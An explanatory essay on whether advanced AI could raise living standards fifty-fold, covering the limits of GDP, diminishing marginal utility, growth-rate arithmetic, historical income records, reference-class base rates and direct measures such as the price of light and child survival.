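# Could advanced technology raise living standards so far that life today looks deprived?

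## The question and the measures of living standards

Living standards are the goods, services, health and free time that people have, whether or not these make them happier. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) puts living standards in the United States at around 50 times those in the least developed nations. He adds that conditions in those nations are not much better than what most people lived with for most of history. An average American who had to live that way would call it severe deprivation.

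Economists and philosophers have asked whether technology could open a gap that large again, so that ordinary life in today's rich countries would look poor to people in the future. John Maynard Keynes speculated about this in a 1930 essay. The recent debate centres on artificial intelligence (AI). Machines able to do nearly all human work might raise output much faster than any earlier invention did, but many researchers think they could also cause a catastrophe.

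### Three separate claims

People who say that we should press on with technology because it will make the present look deprived are claiming that it could raise living standards enormously, that it is likely to, and that we should pursue the gain despite the risk of catastrophe. The first claim does not imply the second, and even a likely gain may not justify the risk.

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a 2025 paper by Wynne and Derr, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, illustrates the difference between what could happen and what is likely. It charts four paths for American income per person up to 2050. Income stays on its old trend, gets a small lift from AI, rises steeply as machines learn to produce everything, or falls to zero because humanity is extinct. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for either extreme path. The path they found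 more reasonable adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for a decade, which raises income by a few thousand dollars per person by 2050.

In a later essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects the tasks that machines still do badly to hold back the gains for some time. On the blog Bayesian Investor (2026), its author complains that even the fastest of Jones's main scenarios has growth reaching only 13 percent a year by 2040, and expects at least 30 percent instead. All of these people accept that a very large gain is conceivable, but they disagree about how likely it is and when it would come.

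The "ought" claim brings in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, such as under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Jones's own models use a narrower definition, in which the bad outcome is that everyone dies. In *The AI Dilemma*, the published version of the earlier paper, Jones (2024) examines when society should continue with rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The choice is hard because, as Jones observes, the world in which AI raises living standards profoundly is also the world in which it seems most likely to threaten human survival, since both depend on the machines being very capable. An argument that the gains will be enormous therefore does not settle whether to pursue them, and it may even be a reason to worry more.

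### What income figures count and what they miss

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. "Final" means that a loaf of bread is counted but the flour in it is not counted separately. Dividing GDP by the population gives GDP per capita, and adjusting that for inflation gives real GDP per capita, which economists usually use to compare living standards. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that this is a good proxy for living standards because so much of what people need has a price, including food, clothing, housing, health care and travel.

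To adjust incomes for inflation, statisticians track the cost of a basket of goods. If incomes rise by 5 percent and the cost of the basket rises by 3 percent, real income has risen by about 2 percent. But the goods in the basket change. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* cites research on dresses that sold for $5.98. That price bought a durable gingham dress in 1922, a silk and wool dress with embroidered sleeves in 1925, and an even more ornate all-silk dress in 1928. An index that tracked only the price would show no change over those six years. Statistical offices try to adjust for better quality, but this requires judgement, and a wholly new good has no earlier price to compare with.

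New goods can matter more than any amount of the old ones. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* takes this example from Trammell and Jones, who also show how badly GDP can mislead when new goods appear. In *When GDP Misleads* (2026), they imagine an economy that produces only food until string quartets are invented. Productivity grows by 5 percent a year in food and 1 percent in quartets. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on music. Measured growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending, so it falls from 5 percent towards 1. Without quartets, growth would have stayed at 5 percent forever and GDP would eventually have been higher by an arbitrarily large factor, even though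 people would have been worse off.

In the future, measured output could rise enormously while people mostly get more of the same goods and services, or it could rise modestly while daily life is transformed.

GDP per capita is also an average, which need not match what a typical person receives. Real wages, meaning pay adjusted for consumer prices, come closer for people who live by working. The two measures can diverge. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), a proposal for a new welfare measure, cites figures in which output per unit of labour in high-income countries rose by 29 percent between 1999 and 2024, while real wages rose by 15 percent. Part of such a gap can come from using different price indexes for output and pay, so not all of it is necessarily income that went to owners instead of workers. Real wages also leave out pensions, public services and income from property, so they would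 be an even poorer measure of how people lived if machines did most of the work.

Complaints about GDP's other omissions are older. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from them, and the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* repeats his warning. GDP leaves out unpaid care and housework. It counts the timber from a felled forest but subtracts nothing for the loss of the forest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a May 2026 speech that GDP also counts a dollar of output the same whether it goes to a billionaire or to someone who is hungry. The Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune printed the speech as *Bring the GDP Dashboard's indicators to life* (2026).

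Health and free time are part of living standards as defined above, but they are among the things GDP measures worst, and AI might change both a great deal. If people used higher productivity to work half as much, their lives could improve while output stayed the same. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) says AI-based medical research could give the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life, and suggests that such gains might matter more for well-being than extra growth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds the problem of digital goods that AI supplies for free, which barely register in GDP because they have no price.

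GDP per capita is still the most practical measure. Economists have estimates of it for many countries and long periods, and nearly all forecasts of AI's economic effects use it or something close to it.

### Why more income adds less well-being

An extra $1,000 a year can change the life of a family that lives on $2,000, while a family with $200,000 may hardly notice it. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit of income adds less to well-being ("utility") than the one before. Almost nobody disputes this, but people disagree about how quickly the gains shrink, and whether they shrink so fast that well-being can never pass a certain level.

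On one view, well-being rises with income without limit, but more and more slowly. A common version holds that every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. A fifty-fold gain in income is between five and six doublings, so it would add between five and six times as much well-being as one doubling, and a second fifty-fold gain would add the same amount again.

On the other view, well-being approaches a ceiling. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of income closes half of the remaining distance to the ceiling. A fifty-fold gain then closes 98 percent of it, and all later growth can close only the last 2 percent. The value of that first fifty-fold gain depends on how far below the ceiling people are today. If citizens of rich countries are already near it, they would gain little from growth but could lose nearly everything in a catastrophe. Jones's formula for weighing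 growth against extinction therefore leads to very different recommendations under the two views.

Trammell and Jones argue, though, that new goods raise the ceiling on well-being. Any fixed set of goods can provide only so much, since no number of apples or iPhones gives infinite satisfaction. They test the idea with the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce a small risk of death. If workers demand an extra $1,000 a year for a job that kills one more worker in 10,000 each year, the implied value is $10 million. Using the growth of this value in the United States, Trammell and Jones estimate that well-being over a lifetime may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling by the usual calculation from consumption. The estimate depends heavily on the interest rate, however. If the correct rate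 is 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, the same method implies that well-being fell by more than half. The argument that new goods raise the ceiling seems sound, but nobody yet has a dependable figure for how much they have raised it.

### How long a fifty-fold gain would take

A fifty-fold rise in average income would put the future about as far ahead of the present as the United States is ahead of the poorest countries, so it is a reasonable test of whether life today would look deprived. Income that grows at a rate *g* each year multiplies by (1 + *g*) each year, so a fifty-fold rise takes ln 50 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

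| Yearly growth of income per person | Years to a fifty-fold gain | Year reached, starting from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 198 | 2224 |
| 3.5% | 114 | 2140 |
| 10% | 41 | 2067 |
| 15% | 28 | 2054 |
| 30% | 15 | 2041 |
| 100% (doubling every year) | under 6 | 2032 |

(Jones gets a 55-fold gain from 40 years at 10 percent. He lets growth compound continuously and not once a year, which makes it slightly faster.)

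American income per person has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, according to Wynne and Derr, and is now about 18 times as high. At that pace, a fifty-fold gain would take a little over two centuries. A child born in 2026 who lived to 80 would see average income rise four- or fivefold, a large gain but not enough to make life fundamentally different. It would be that child's distant descendants who saw our conditions as we see those of the poorest countries today.

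For the same child to see the whole fifty-fold gain by age 80, growth would have to average about 5 percent a year. At 10 percent, many people who are now 40 would live to see it. At 30 percent, the threshold economists often use for "explosive" growth of world output, it would arrive before today's infants had left school.

The growth rate therefore determines who receives most of the gain. At 2 percent growth, most of it goes to people not yet born, while any catastrophe in the next few decades would harm people alive today. Someone who cares mainly about the living would have little reason to accept much danger for that gain. At 10 percent or more, people alive today also stand to benefit, and those who are old or ill lose something by waiting.

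No technology of the past 150 years has lastingly raised American growth above its 2 percent trend, so rates like these would need an unusual cause. The one usually proposed is full automation, in which machines can do every task in producing goods and ideas at least as cheaply as people. Those tasks include nursing, plumbing and laboratory work, which require capable robots as well as software.

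AI had not reached that point in December 2026, but it was already speeding up its own development. *The Indian Express* reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the evaluation nonprofit METR had found test scores of models from the AI company Anthropic rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, answered "not yet" when asked whether six leading models could automate the work of their research group, Epoch AI.

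### Which evidence bears on which claim

Historical income records help us judge whether an enormous gain in living standards is possible by showing how often and how fast such gains have happened before. Direct measures, such as the labour needed for an hour of light or the share of children who survive, capture improvements that price indexes miss. Neither is enough to predict what happens once machines do the inventing. Growth theory can be used to make such predictions under stated assumptions, and engineering estimates of energy and materials show where physical limits would constrain growth.

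Forecasts and current economic data help in judging whether the gain is likely and when it might come, but data from an economy that still depends on human workers are only weak evidence about one that does not. Research on distribution covers who would receive the income. Well-being studies address whether people far richer than today's rich would be better off, but they rely on extrapolation because nobody has yet lived at fifty times the present American average in a society where that was ordinary.

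To help judge whether people should pursue the gain, economists can use models to calculate how much risk of extinction a given benefit would justify. The calculation requires an assumption about how well-being depends on income and another about how much future lives should count, which is a moral question.

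## Historical income records as a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, used as a starting estimate before considering what is special about the new case. Finding one for a fifty-fold gain in average income requires income data from well before governments collected any. The standard collection is the Maddison Project Database, which continues the work of the British economist Angus Maddison. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) covers 169 countries up to 2022, and a few of its series start in the year 1.

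### How historians estimate income without statistics

Before 1900 no official statistics covered a country's whole output, so historians have to piece together an estimate. In principle they can add up everything people earned, everything they spent on finished goods, or everything each industry produced minus its inputs. For the nineteenth century, they can often come close to this using censuses, tax records, trade figures and wage lists.

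For earlier centuries, economic historians mostly estimate income indirectly. They start with wages and food prices, which show how much a labourer's family could afford to eat. They multiply that by the population to roughly estimate farm output, and use the share of people living in towns to roughly estimate all other output. Tax surveys provide a few direct checks, for England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514. According to the Maddison Project's documentation in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, Maddison's original dataset had 158 observations from before 1820, and the 2023 release has close to 2,800.

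Comparing countries adds more error. A dollar buys more in a poor country than in a rich one, so historians use "international dollars", each of which buys what one US dollar would buy in the United States in a chosen year. Good measurements of these price differences exist only for recent decades, so historians estimate earlier incomes by working backward from recent ones using each country's growth rates. This can turn a small distortion in the recent figures into an absurd estimate for the distant past. When Bolt and van Zanden tried this with 2011 prices, in a chapter for the OECD, Iraq came out as the richest country in the world in 1820, perhaps because oil was so expensive in 2011. They kept Maddison's 1990 prices for the earlier period because those agreed better with independent comparisons of countries before 1940. They rate the quality of the 1820 estimates as moderate for western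 Europe, North America, Australasia and East Asia, and low everywhere else.

The errors matter most to anyone reading the series year by year. In *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts*, van Zanden and Bolt warn that the margins of error are too wide for precise statements about single years. For Holland in the 1540s, they can say only that 1546 was rather bad and 1547 much better.

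World income figures from before 1500 are closer to assumptions than to estimates. Maddison put average world income at $467 in the year 1 and $667 in 1820, in 1990 prices. But many early entries are exactly $400, which was roughly his figure for bare subsistence. Elio Lo Cascio and Paolo Malanima estimate that average income in western Europe was about $1,000 in the year 1, compared with Maddison's $576. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) combines Maddison's early growth rates with later ones from the Maddison Project and the World Bank, and rounds the older figures to reflect their uncertainty.

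The flat line for average income before 1820 is partly an assumption, but it cannot be far wrong. Average income in 1820 was about $1,170 a year in 2011 prices, and people cannot live for long on much less than $700, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty in those prices. Even if everyone in the year 1 lived at that minimum, growth over the next 18 centuries averaged at most 0.03 percent a year. If growth had averaged 0.2 percent, average income in the year 1 would have been $31, which is too little to survive on.

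### The rise since 1820

World income per person rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which announced the 2023 release. That is nearly a fourteenfold gain, or about 1.3 percent a year. The OECD chapter, which uses a slightly earlier version of the data, gives these figures for leading countries in 2011 dollars:

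| | 1820 | 1870 | 1950 | 2016 | Multiple, 1820–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1,174 | 1,498 | 3,351 | 14,700 | 12.5 |
| United Kingdom | 3,306 | 5,829 | 11,061 | 37,334 | 11 |
| Netherlands | 3,006 | 4,422 | 9,558 | 45,600 | 15 |
| France | 1,809 | 2,990 | 8,266 | 37,124 | 21 |
| Sweden | 1,415 | 2,144 | 10,742 | 44,659 | 32 |
| United States | 2,674 | 4,803 | 15,240 | 53,015 | 20 |
| Japan | 1,317 | 1,580 | 3,062 | 37,465 | 28 |
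| China | 1,070 | 945 | 799 | 12,569 | 12 |

Income did not grow fifty-fold in any of these countries over two centuries, so the gap between the richest and poorest countries today is wider than the gap between any country in the table now and in 1820. One reason is that the early leaders started out richer. Britain in 1820 was already more than three times as rich as the poorest countries are now. Another is that GDP badly understates some gains (the price of light is the classic example), so the true multiples may be higher.

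### The Malthusian trap

In 1798, the English economist Thomas Malthus gave the usual explanation for the long stagnation. When farmers learn to grow more grain on the same land, people eat better, marry earlier and lose fewer children, so the population grows. But the amount of land stays the same, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Income per person gradually falls until births and deaths balance again. Better technology therefore increased the population but left people about as poor as their ancestors.

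The same mechanism works in reverse. The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed between a third and a half of the population, which left the survivors with more land each. In the Maddison Project's 2020 release, English income per person rises from $1,229 in 1348 to $1,717 in 1400, a 40 percent gain that owed little to invention.

The trap was looser in some places than in others. Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) found that several European economies grew for decades at a time before the growth petered out. England and Holland seem to have done better. The overview chapter *Preindustrial economic growth* reports that both were substantially richer in 1750 than in 1500, while income on the rest of the continent stagnated or fell.

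The sociologist Jack Goldstone disputes even this exception because Dutch income in 1800–07 was only 4.4 percent above its level in the 1590s. *Dating the Great Divergence* replies that an economy can go a century without growth in two ways. Some economies grew and then shrank back to where they had started. Others grew, levelled off and later grew again, so their income rose over the long run. England seems to fit the second pattern, with income of $1,717 in 1400, $1,691 in 1600, $2,412 in 1700 and $3,343 in 1800.

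When growth began depends on the measure used. The economic historian Gregory Clark traced the wages of English building workers from 1209 to 2004 and found no trend in their purchasing power before 1800. But he also noticed that from about 1640 England could support a larger population at the same wage, so its technology must have been improving.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, formally separate the effects of plague and technology on wages. A plague reduces the number of workers sharing the land, while better technology raises what a given number of workers can earn, so the paper estimates productivity from wages and population together. It finds no productivity growth in England before 1600, growth of a few percent per decade from then until the early nineteenth century, and faster growth after that.

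The dates that Clark and Bouscasse and colleagues give for the start of productivity growth therefore differ by only a few decades. The gap between that start and the time when building workers could buy noticeably more was longer, about two centuries on Clark's figures. Someone looking at English wages in 1750 would have had little reason to expect the rise that followed.

### Whether ordinary people shared the gains

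Even once output was growing quickly, pay lagged behind. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Allen named this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of English factory workers. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 percent against 90 percent.

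Allen thinks the new machinery made capital scarce, so a larger share of income went to owners of capital until they had saved and invested enough to raise wages too. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the weak wages to rapid population growth instead. Clark's wage series shows workers gaining earlier than Allen's does. In Allen's figures, the pause in wage growth lasted sixty years, longer than most people's working lives.

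In 2023, Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel made a more radical challenge to the usual account, in which the great majority of people lived in extreme poverty around 1820 and economic growth then lifted most of them out of it. They examined wages, human height and death rates since the sixteenth century, and concluded that unskilled city labourers in most regions could normally keep a family above a basic standard by working about 250 days a year. They argue that extreme poverty resulted mainly from upheaval, such as war, famine and colonial dispossession, and that the spread of capitalism often made things worse. They date lasting improvement to the 1880s in north-western Europe and the mid-twentieth century in most other places, and credit much of it to labour, socialist and anti-colonial movements.

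The wage evidence also has weaknesses. Most people were peasants, not city labourers, and nobody knows how many days of paid work a labourer could find. But the GDP figures are no better at capturing food that families grew for themselves or gathered from common land. Sullivan and Hickel's timing also fits part of the Maddison record. Indian income per person rose 16 percent, from $850 in 1870 to $987 in 1950, and India was under British rule for most of that period.

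If they are right, people at the bottom in 1820 were less poor than the usual account implies, and several generations in the colonies lived through a global boom without benefiting. The rise in average income since 1950 would be just as large. Their work undermines the assumption that such a rise reaches most people promptly, or without political pressure.

### The fastest national cases

South Korea's income per person grew 32-fold after 1950, Taiwan's 30-fold and Singapore's 27-fold, according to Axios' *A look at global generational growth* (2019), citing an analysis by Max Roser of Our World in Data. The world average rose 4.4-fold over the same period. Our World in Data's *Which countries achieved economic growth?* puts Taiwanese income at $1,400 in 1950, about the same as Sierra Leone's, and at $42,300 in 2016.

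A 32-fold gain in 66 years is about 5.4 percent a year. At that pace, a fifty-fold gain takes 74 years, or roughly one lifetime. A South Korean born in 1950 therefore came fairly close to living through a gain that large.

China's gain was smaller, nearly sixteenfold between 1950 and 2016. Official Chinese statistics would give a larger figure, but the Maddison Project uses lower growth rates from the economist Harry Wu, partly because the official rates imply that the average Chinese person lived well below subsistence from 1890 until the early 1950s.

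These cases show that a society can survive a transformation on this scale within a lifetime and come out much better off, but they are weaker evidence about the future of rich countries. South Korea and Taiwan could import machines, methods and scientific knowledge that other countries had spent two centuries developing, and they could sell to customers who were already rich. Countries at the technological frontier have nobody to copy, so sustained 5 percent growth in the United States, which has no precedent, would probably require machines that invent much faster than people have.

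### Three reference classes

Calculating a base rate from these records requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases that count as comparable. At least three choices are reasonable, and they lead to very different base rates.

**Major technologies since 1870.** On this view, AI is the latest in a line of important inventions. Wynne and Derr say that people once considered electrification, the internal combustion engine and computers at least as important as AI is considered now. Yet American growth kept to its 2 percent trend through all three. Computers probably came closest to breaking the trend, with a productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s and ended around the financial crisis of 2007–09.

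Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough probability from a record like this. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). No successes in three trials gives 20 percent. Adding the telephone, aircraft, antibiotics, plastics and nuclear power brings the record to no successes in eight trials, which lowers the chance to 10 percent. If AI also fails to break the trend, a fifty-fold gain takes about two centuries.

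How steady growth looks depends on the starting date. In the Maddison figures, American income grew by about 1.2 percent a year between 1820 and 1870, so growth did speed up once, just before the period usually measured. Each new technology may also have kept growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise have fallen, which is a question for growth theory.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2000 that the history of world output fits a sequence of three "growth modes": hunting, farming and industry. In Hanson's later round figures, output doubled every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years or so in the industrial era. If another jump of similar size came, the world economy would double in between a week and a month.

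The world economy has jumped to a faster mode of growth twice in the roughly 10,000 years since farming began, which suggests a chance of about 2 percent per century of another jump. The appearance of humans could count as a third, earlier jump. Hanson instead measures time by how much the economy has grown, which makes a new mode look much closer. Each earlier mode multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next one took over. Since 1820 income per person has risen more than twelvefold and population about sevenfold, so output is up roughly ninety-fold. At 3 percent growth a year, it would reach 250 times its 1820 level around the middle of this century. Hanson described the inference as weak, which seems right given so few cases.

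Hanson's growth modes describe total output, whereas living standards depend on output per person. Farming made the world economy grow far faster than hunting had, but nearly all of the extra output went into feeding more people. Of the shifts to farming and to industry, only the shift to industry made the average person much richer.

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaced Hanson's separate modes with one smooth curve in 2020. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate *g* depends on the size of the economy *Y*:

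*g* = *sY*<sup>*B*</sup>

If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If *B* is positive, a bigger economy grows faster, and each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25, and so on, the total time never exceeds 200 years, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. The usual reason for expecting a positive *B* is that more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output further.

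Roodman added random shocks and fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the median projection, output reached infinity in 2047. Roodman did not believe this could happen, but took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than 150 years of steady American growth suggest. The early data are a serious weakness because they rest on the same assumptions about subsistence that produced Maddison's entries of $400. The Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that these data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few separate jumps with different causes.

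One base rate that requires no theory about technology is the share of **centuries in which average income at least doubled**. Average world income rose from $1,174 in 1820 to $2,212 in 1900, just short of doubling, and then to $9,915 in 2000. Of the twenty centuries since the year 1, the twentieth clearly qualifies and the nineteenth is borderline. On Maddison's figures, average income grew elevenfold between the year 1 and 1989. At that average pace, a fifty-fold gain would take more than 3,000 years. It would take about 260 years if future centuries all resembled the twentieth. During the twentieth century, income rose less than sixfold in the United States and nearly sixteenfold in Japan, both well short of fifty-fold.

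| Reference class | Past record | What it implies for a fifty-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Major technologies since 1870 | None of three to eight raised US growth lastingly | About 200 years, with a 10–20% chance that AI breaks the trend |
| Growth regimes, by calendar time | Two changes in 10,000 years | About a 2% chance per century of a new regime |
| Growth regimes, by size of the economy | A new mode after output grew a few hundred-fold | Possible within decades, if output outruns population |
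| All centuries since the year 1 | One or two doublings in twenty | More than 3,000 years |
| The twentieth century alone | A 4.5-fold gain | About 260 years |

The main disagreement is over whether AI resembles electricity or farming. Electric motors changed what workers could do, but people still had to run the factories and make the discoveries. AI that helps people with some of their tasks looks similar, so the record since 1870 seems the right guide to its effects. Full automation would end the dependence on people, which nothing since 1870 has done. That makes earlier changes of regime, such as the move to farming, the closer comparison, though the evidence about them is poor. Much of the argument over base rates is therefore about whether full automation will happen, which can't be determined from income records.

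### A slowing economy and a handful of cases

The growth rate of world output has fallen by nearly half since the 1960s. In Roodman's model, a larger economy grows faster, so growth should have risen. Roodman acknowledges the mismatch. The model has done badly throughout a period in which the world economy more than quadrupled, though the mismatch looks minor on a chart that covers 12,000 years. A curve in which growth peaks around 1960 and then declines would fit the recent record better.

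Part of the slowdown comes from lower population growth, and income per person has slowed less. In the Maddison data, world income per person grew by 3.1 percent a year in the 1960s, 1.3 percent in the 1980s and 2.9 percent in the 2000s. But the recovery came mostly from China and other countries that were catching up. American growth per person fell from 2.9 percent in the 1960s to 0.7 percent in the 2000s, a decade that included the financial crisis. The Groningen centre also notes signs of stagnation in the richest economies.

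The old feedback loop depended on more output leading to more people, and it broke when families in richer countries chose to have fewer children. People who still expect an acceleration can more convincingly reply that machines able to do research would restore the loop, because a factory can build one in days, while raising and training a scientist takes more than twenty years.

Sceptics answer that machines have long been taking over important tasks, from harvesting to calculation, and growth slowed anyway. They expect AI to continue that gradual process. The slowdown is strong evidence against extending Roodman's curve to 2047, but much weaker evidence about growth under full automation.

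The other objection is that two or three changes of regime prove very little, especially when the people counting them chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. That is correct, but a small sample makes an estimate uncertain rather than low. Someone in 1800 with perfect income records back to the year 1 would have found no doubling of world income in any of the eighteen centuries. Laplace's rule would have put the chance of a doubling in the next century at 5 percent. Income then almost doubled in the nineteenth century and more than quadrupled in the twentieth. A better forecast would have required some understanding of what steam engines and organised science would do.

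## Direct measures of past gains in light, survival and free time

The income multiples in the Maddison data depend on price indexes, which account poorly for new goods. Some researchers avoid this problem by picking something people have always wanted and measuring how much of it they had, or how long they worked to get it. Records of light, child survival and free time go back far enough to make such comparisons.

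### Hours of work for an hour of light

The Yale economist William Nordhaus chose lighting because people want the same thing from it, illumination, whether it comes from a fire or a bulb. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), he could therefore follow the price of light through every change of technology since Babylonian times. Comparing travel fares in this way is of little use, because a flight from Lisbon to Angola is a different service from a sea voyage that takes months.

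The unit of light here is the lumen-hour. A candle gives about 13 lumens, so it takes 77 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours, which a modern bulb produces in 54 minutes. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how Nordhaus measured the light from ancient sources. He burned 20 pounds of wood, which lasted three hours, and took readings with a light meter. Then he filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil. An eggcup of oil burned all day, and more brightly than the fire.

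From the output of each source, the cost of its fuel and the wages of the time, Nordhaus worked out how long someone had to work for 1,000 lumen-hours. Human Progress, a website run by the Cato Institute, gives these results:

| Period | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Paleolithic (wood fire) | 58 hours | |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours | 11-fold |
| 1900 | 13 minutes | 25-fold |
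| 1992 | 0.4 seconds | 1,800-fold |

The prehistoric figure is mostly time spent gathering wood, so it is rough. Between 1800 and 1992 the work needed fell about 45,000-fold, partly because pay rose. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, put the dollar price of light in 1992 at one three-hundredth of its 1800 level, which implies that money wages rose about 150-fold. Light has kept getting cheaper since. In a British series in Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, a million lumen-hours cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both in 2000 prices.

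Lighting efficiency improved by 0.04 percent a year between Babylonian lamps and the candles of the early nineteenth century, and by 3.5 percent a year from then until 1992, according to Nordhaus's estimates, as quoted by the American free-market institute AIER. Income data show the same long period of slow growth followed by a sudden rise, but the lighting estimates do not depend on Maddison's assumption that most people in the distant past lived on $400 a year. In a radio interview carried by WFDD, Nordhaus called the lighting pattern "economic history in a nutshell".

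Conventional price indexes missed nearly all of this. When a new product replaces an old one, statisticians usually price both in the month of the switch and attribute the whole price difference to quality. Suppose gaslight costs ten cents for an evening and electric light of the same brightness costs two. An index that tracks gas up to the switch and electricity afterwards leaves out the drop from ten cents to two.

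Nordhaus found that conventional price indexes overstated the rise in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Because the true price fell 300-fold, such an index would have shown light becoming three to five times as expensive.

### Why light may be untypical

Nordhaus then estimated how much errors like this would affect the record of wages as a whole. He sorted goods and services into three groups, from those that had hardly changed, such as food eaten at home, to those that technology had transformed, such as transport and medical care, and guessed the size of the error in each. In official data, American real wages rose 13-fold from 1800 to 1992. Nordhaus's lower estimate was 40-fold, and his higher one was 190-fold, which would be well past the fifty-fold yardstick.

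The economist Charles Hulten checked these figures by working backwards from Americans' disposable income in 1991, which was about $17,200 each. Dividing that by 13 gives $1,300 for 1800, in 1991 dollars, while dividing by 40 gives $430 and dividing by 190 gives $90. The World Bank's old line for extreme poverty, $700 a year in 2011 prices, is about $420 in 1991 prices. The 40-fold estimate therefore implies that the average American of 1800 was just about surviving, and the 190-fold estimate implies that they were starving.

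The higher estimate probably goes wrong because light improved so much more than most things. An open fire wastes nearly all its energy as heat, which left engineers enormous room for improvement. There was no such room in bread or wool, and poor families in 1800 spent most of their money on things like these. Even cars, another great success, improved more slowly. One of the studies that Bresnahan and Gordon introduce found that the real price of a car of given quality fell by about 5 percent a year between 1906 and 1940, roughly a sixfold drop in all. (American statisticians added cars to the consumer price index only in 1935, after most of that fall.)

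Extra light also becomes less valuable as people get more of it, so people's lives have not improved in proportion to the light they use. Yearly use per person rose about 12,000-fold, from 1,100 lumen-hours in 1800 to more than 13 million in 2000, according to AIER. The 1800 figure is equivalent to burning one candle for about 14 minutes a night. Having enough light for a room all evening changes how a family lives, but much of the rest of the increase goes to lighting empty corridors and car parks.

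Nordhaus's study is therefore strong evidence that income statistics can miss a huge gain in a particular good. It is weaker evidence about overall living standards, for which the 40-fold figure seems close to the highest plausible estimate.

### Child survival and length of life

For most of history about half of all children died before they grew up. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) collects the evidence. In Sweden, 40 percent of children died before the age of 15 in the three decades after 1750. The figure was about 45 percent in France and about half in Bavaria. Skeletons from ancient Peru and Iron Age Mallorca indicate similar rates, and the average across studies of 17 hunter-gatherer societies is 49 percent.

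Old burial records are incomplete, and the gaps mostly lead to undercounting deaths, because children's small bones decay faster and parishes often failed to record babies who died soon after birth. The records can also be checked against population growth. Couples commonly had five or more children, yet populations hardly grew, which is possible only if a great many of those children died young.

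About 4 percent of children worldwide now die before 15, and in several countries only 0.3 percent do. The WHO's *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026) reports 37.4 deaths before the age of five per 1,000 births in 2024. Life expectancy is how long a newborn would live if death rates stayed as they were in the year of birth. It rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, with gains at older ages as well as among children. It fell during the pandemic but had almost recovered by 2023, when it was 73.3 years, against 73.4 in 2019, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Years lived in good health came to 62.8 and have recovered more slowly.

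Income statistics do not capture these gains. GDP includes spending on doctors and vaccines, but not the value of more children surviving. In the short run, a fall in child deaths can even reduce GDP per capita, because the same output is divided among more people.

Child survival can improve greatly even where incomes stay low. Niger is much poorer than Britain was in 1820 and has the highest child mortality in the world, at 15 percent, yet its children are far more likely to grow up than Swedish children were in the 1750s. Much of the difference comes from knowledge. Joel Mokyr and Rebecca Stein, whose work Bresnahan and Gordon summarise, credit the germ theory of disease with a large part of the fall in deaths before the First World War. Once families understood how infection spread, they bought more soap, found cleaner water and fed their babies more safely, even if they were no richer.

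Child survival in the richest countries has risen from 50 percent to 99.7 percent, so it can rise by only another 0.3 percentage points. No later generation will look back at childhood in today's Sweden or Japan with the horror we feel about childhood in 1750. People in these countries could still gain a lot in old age, from treatments for dementia or from slower ageing.

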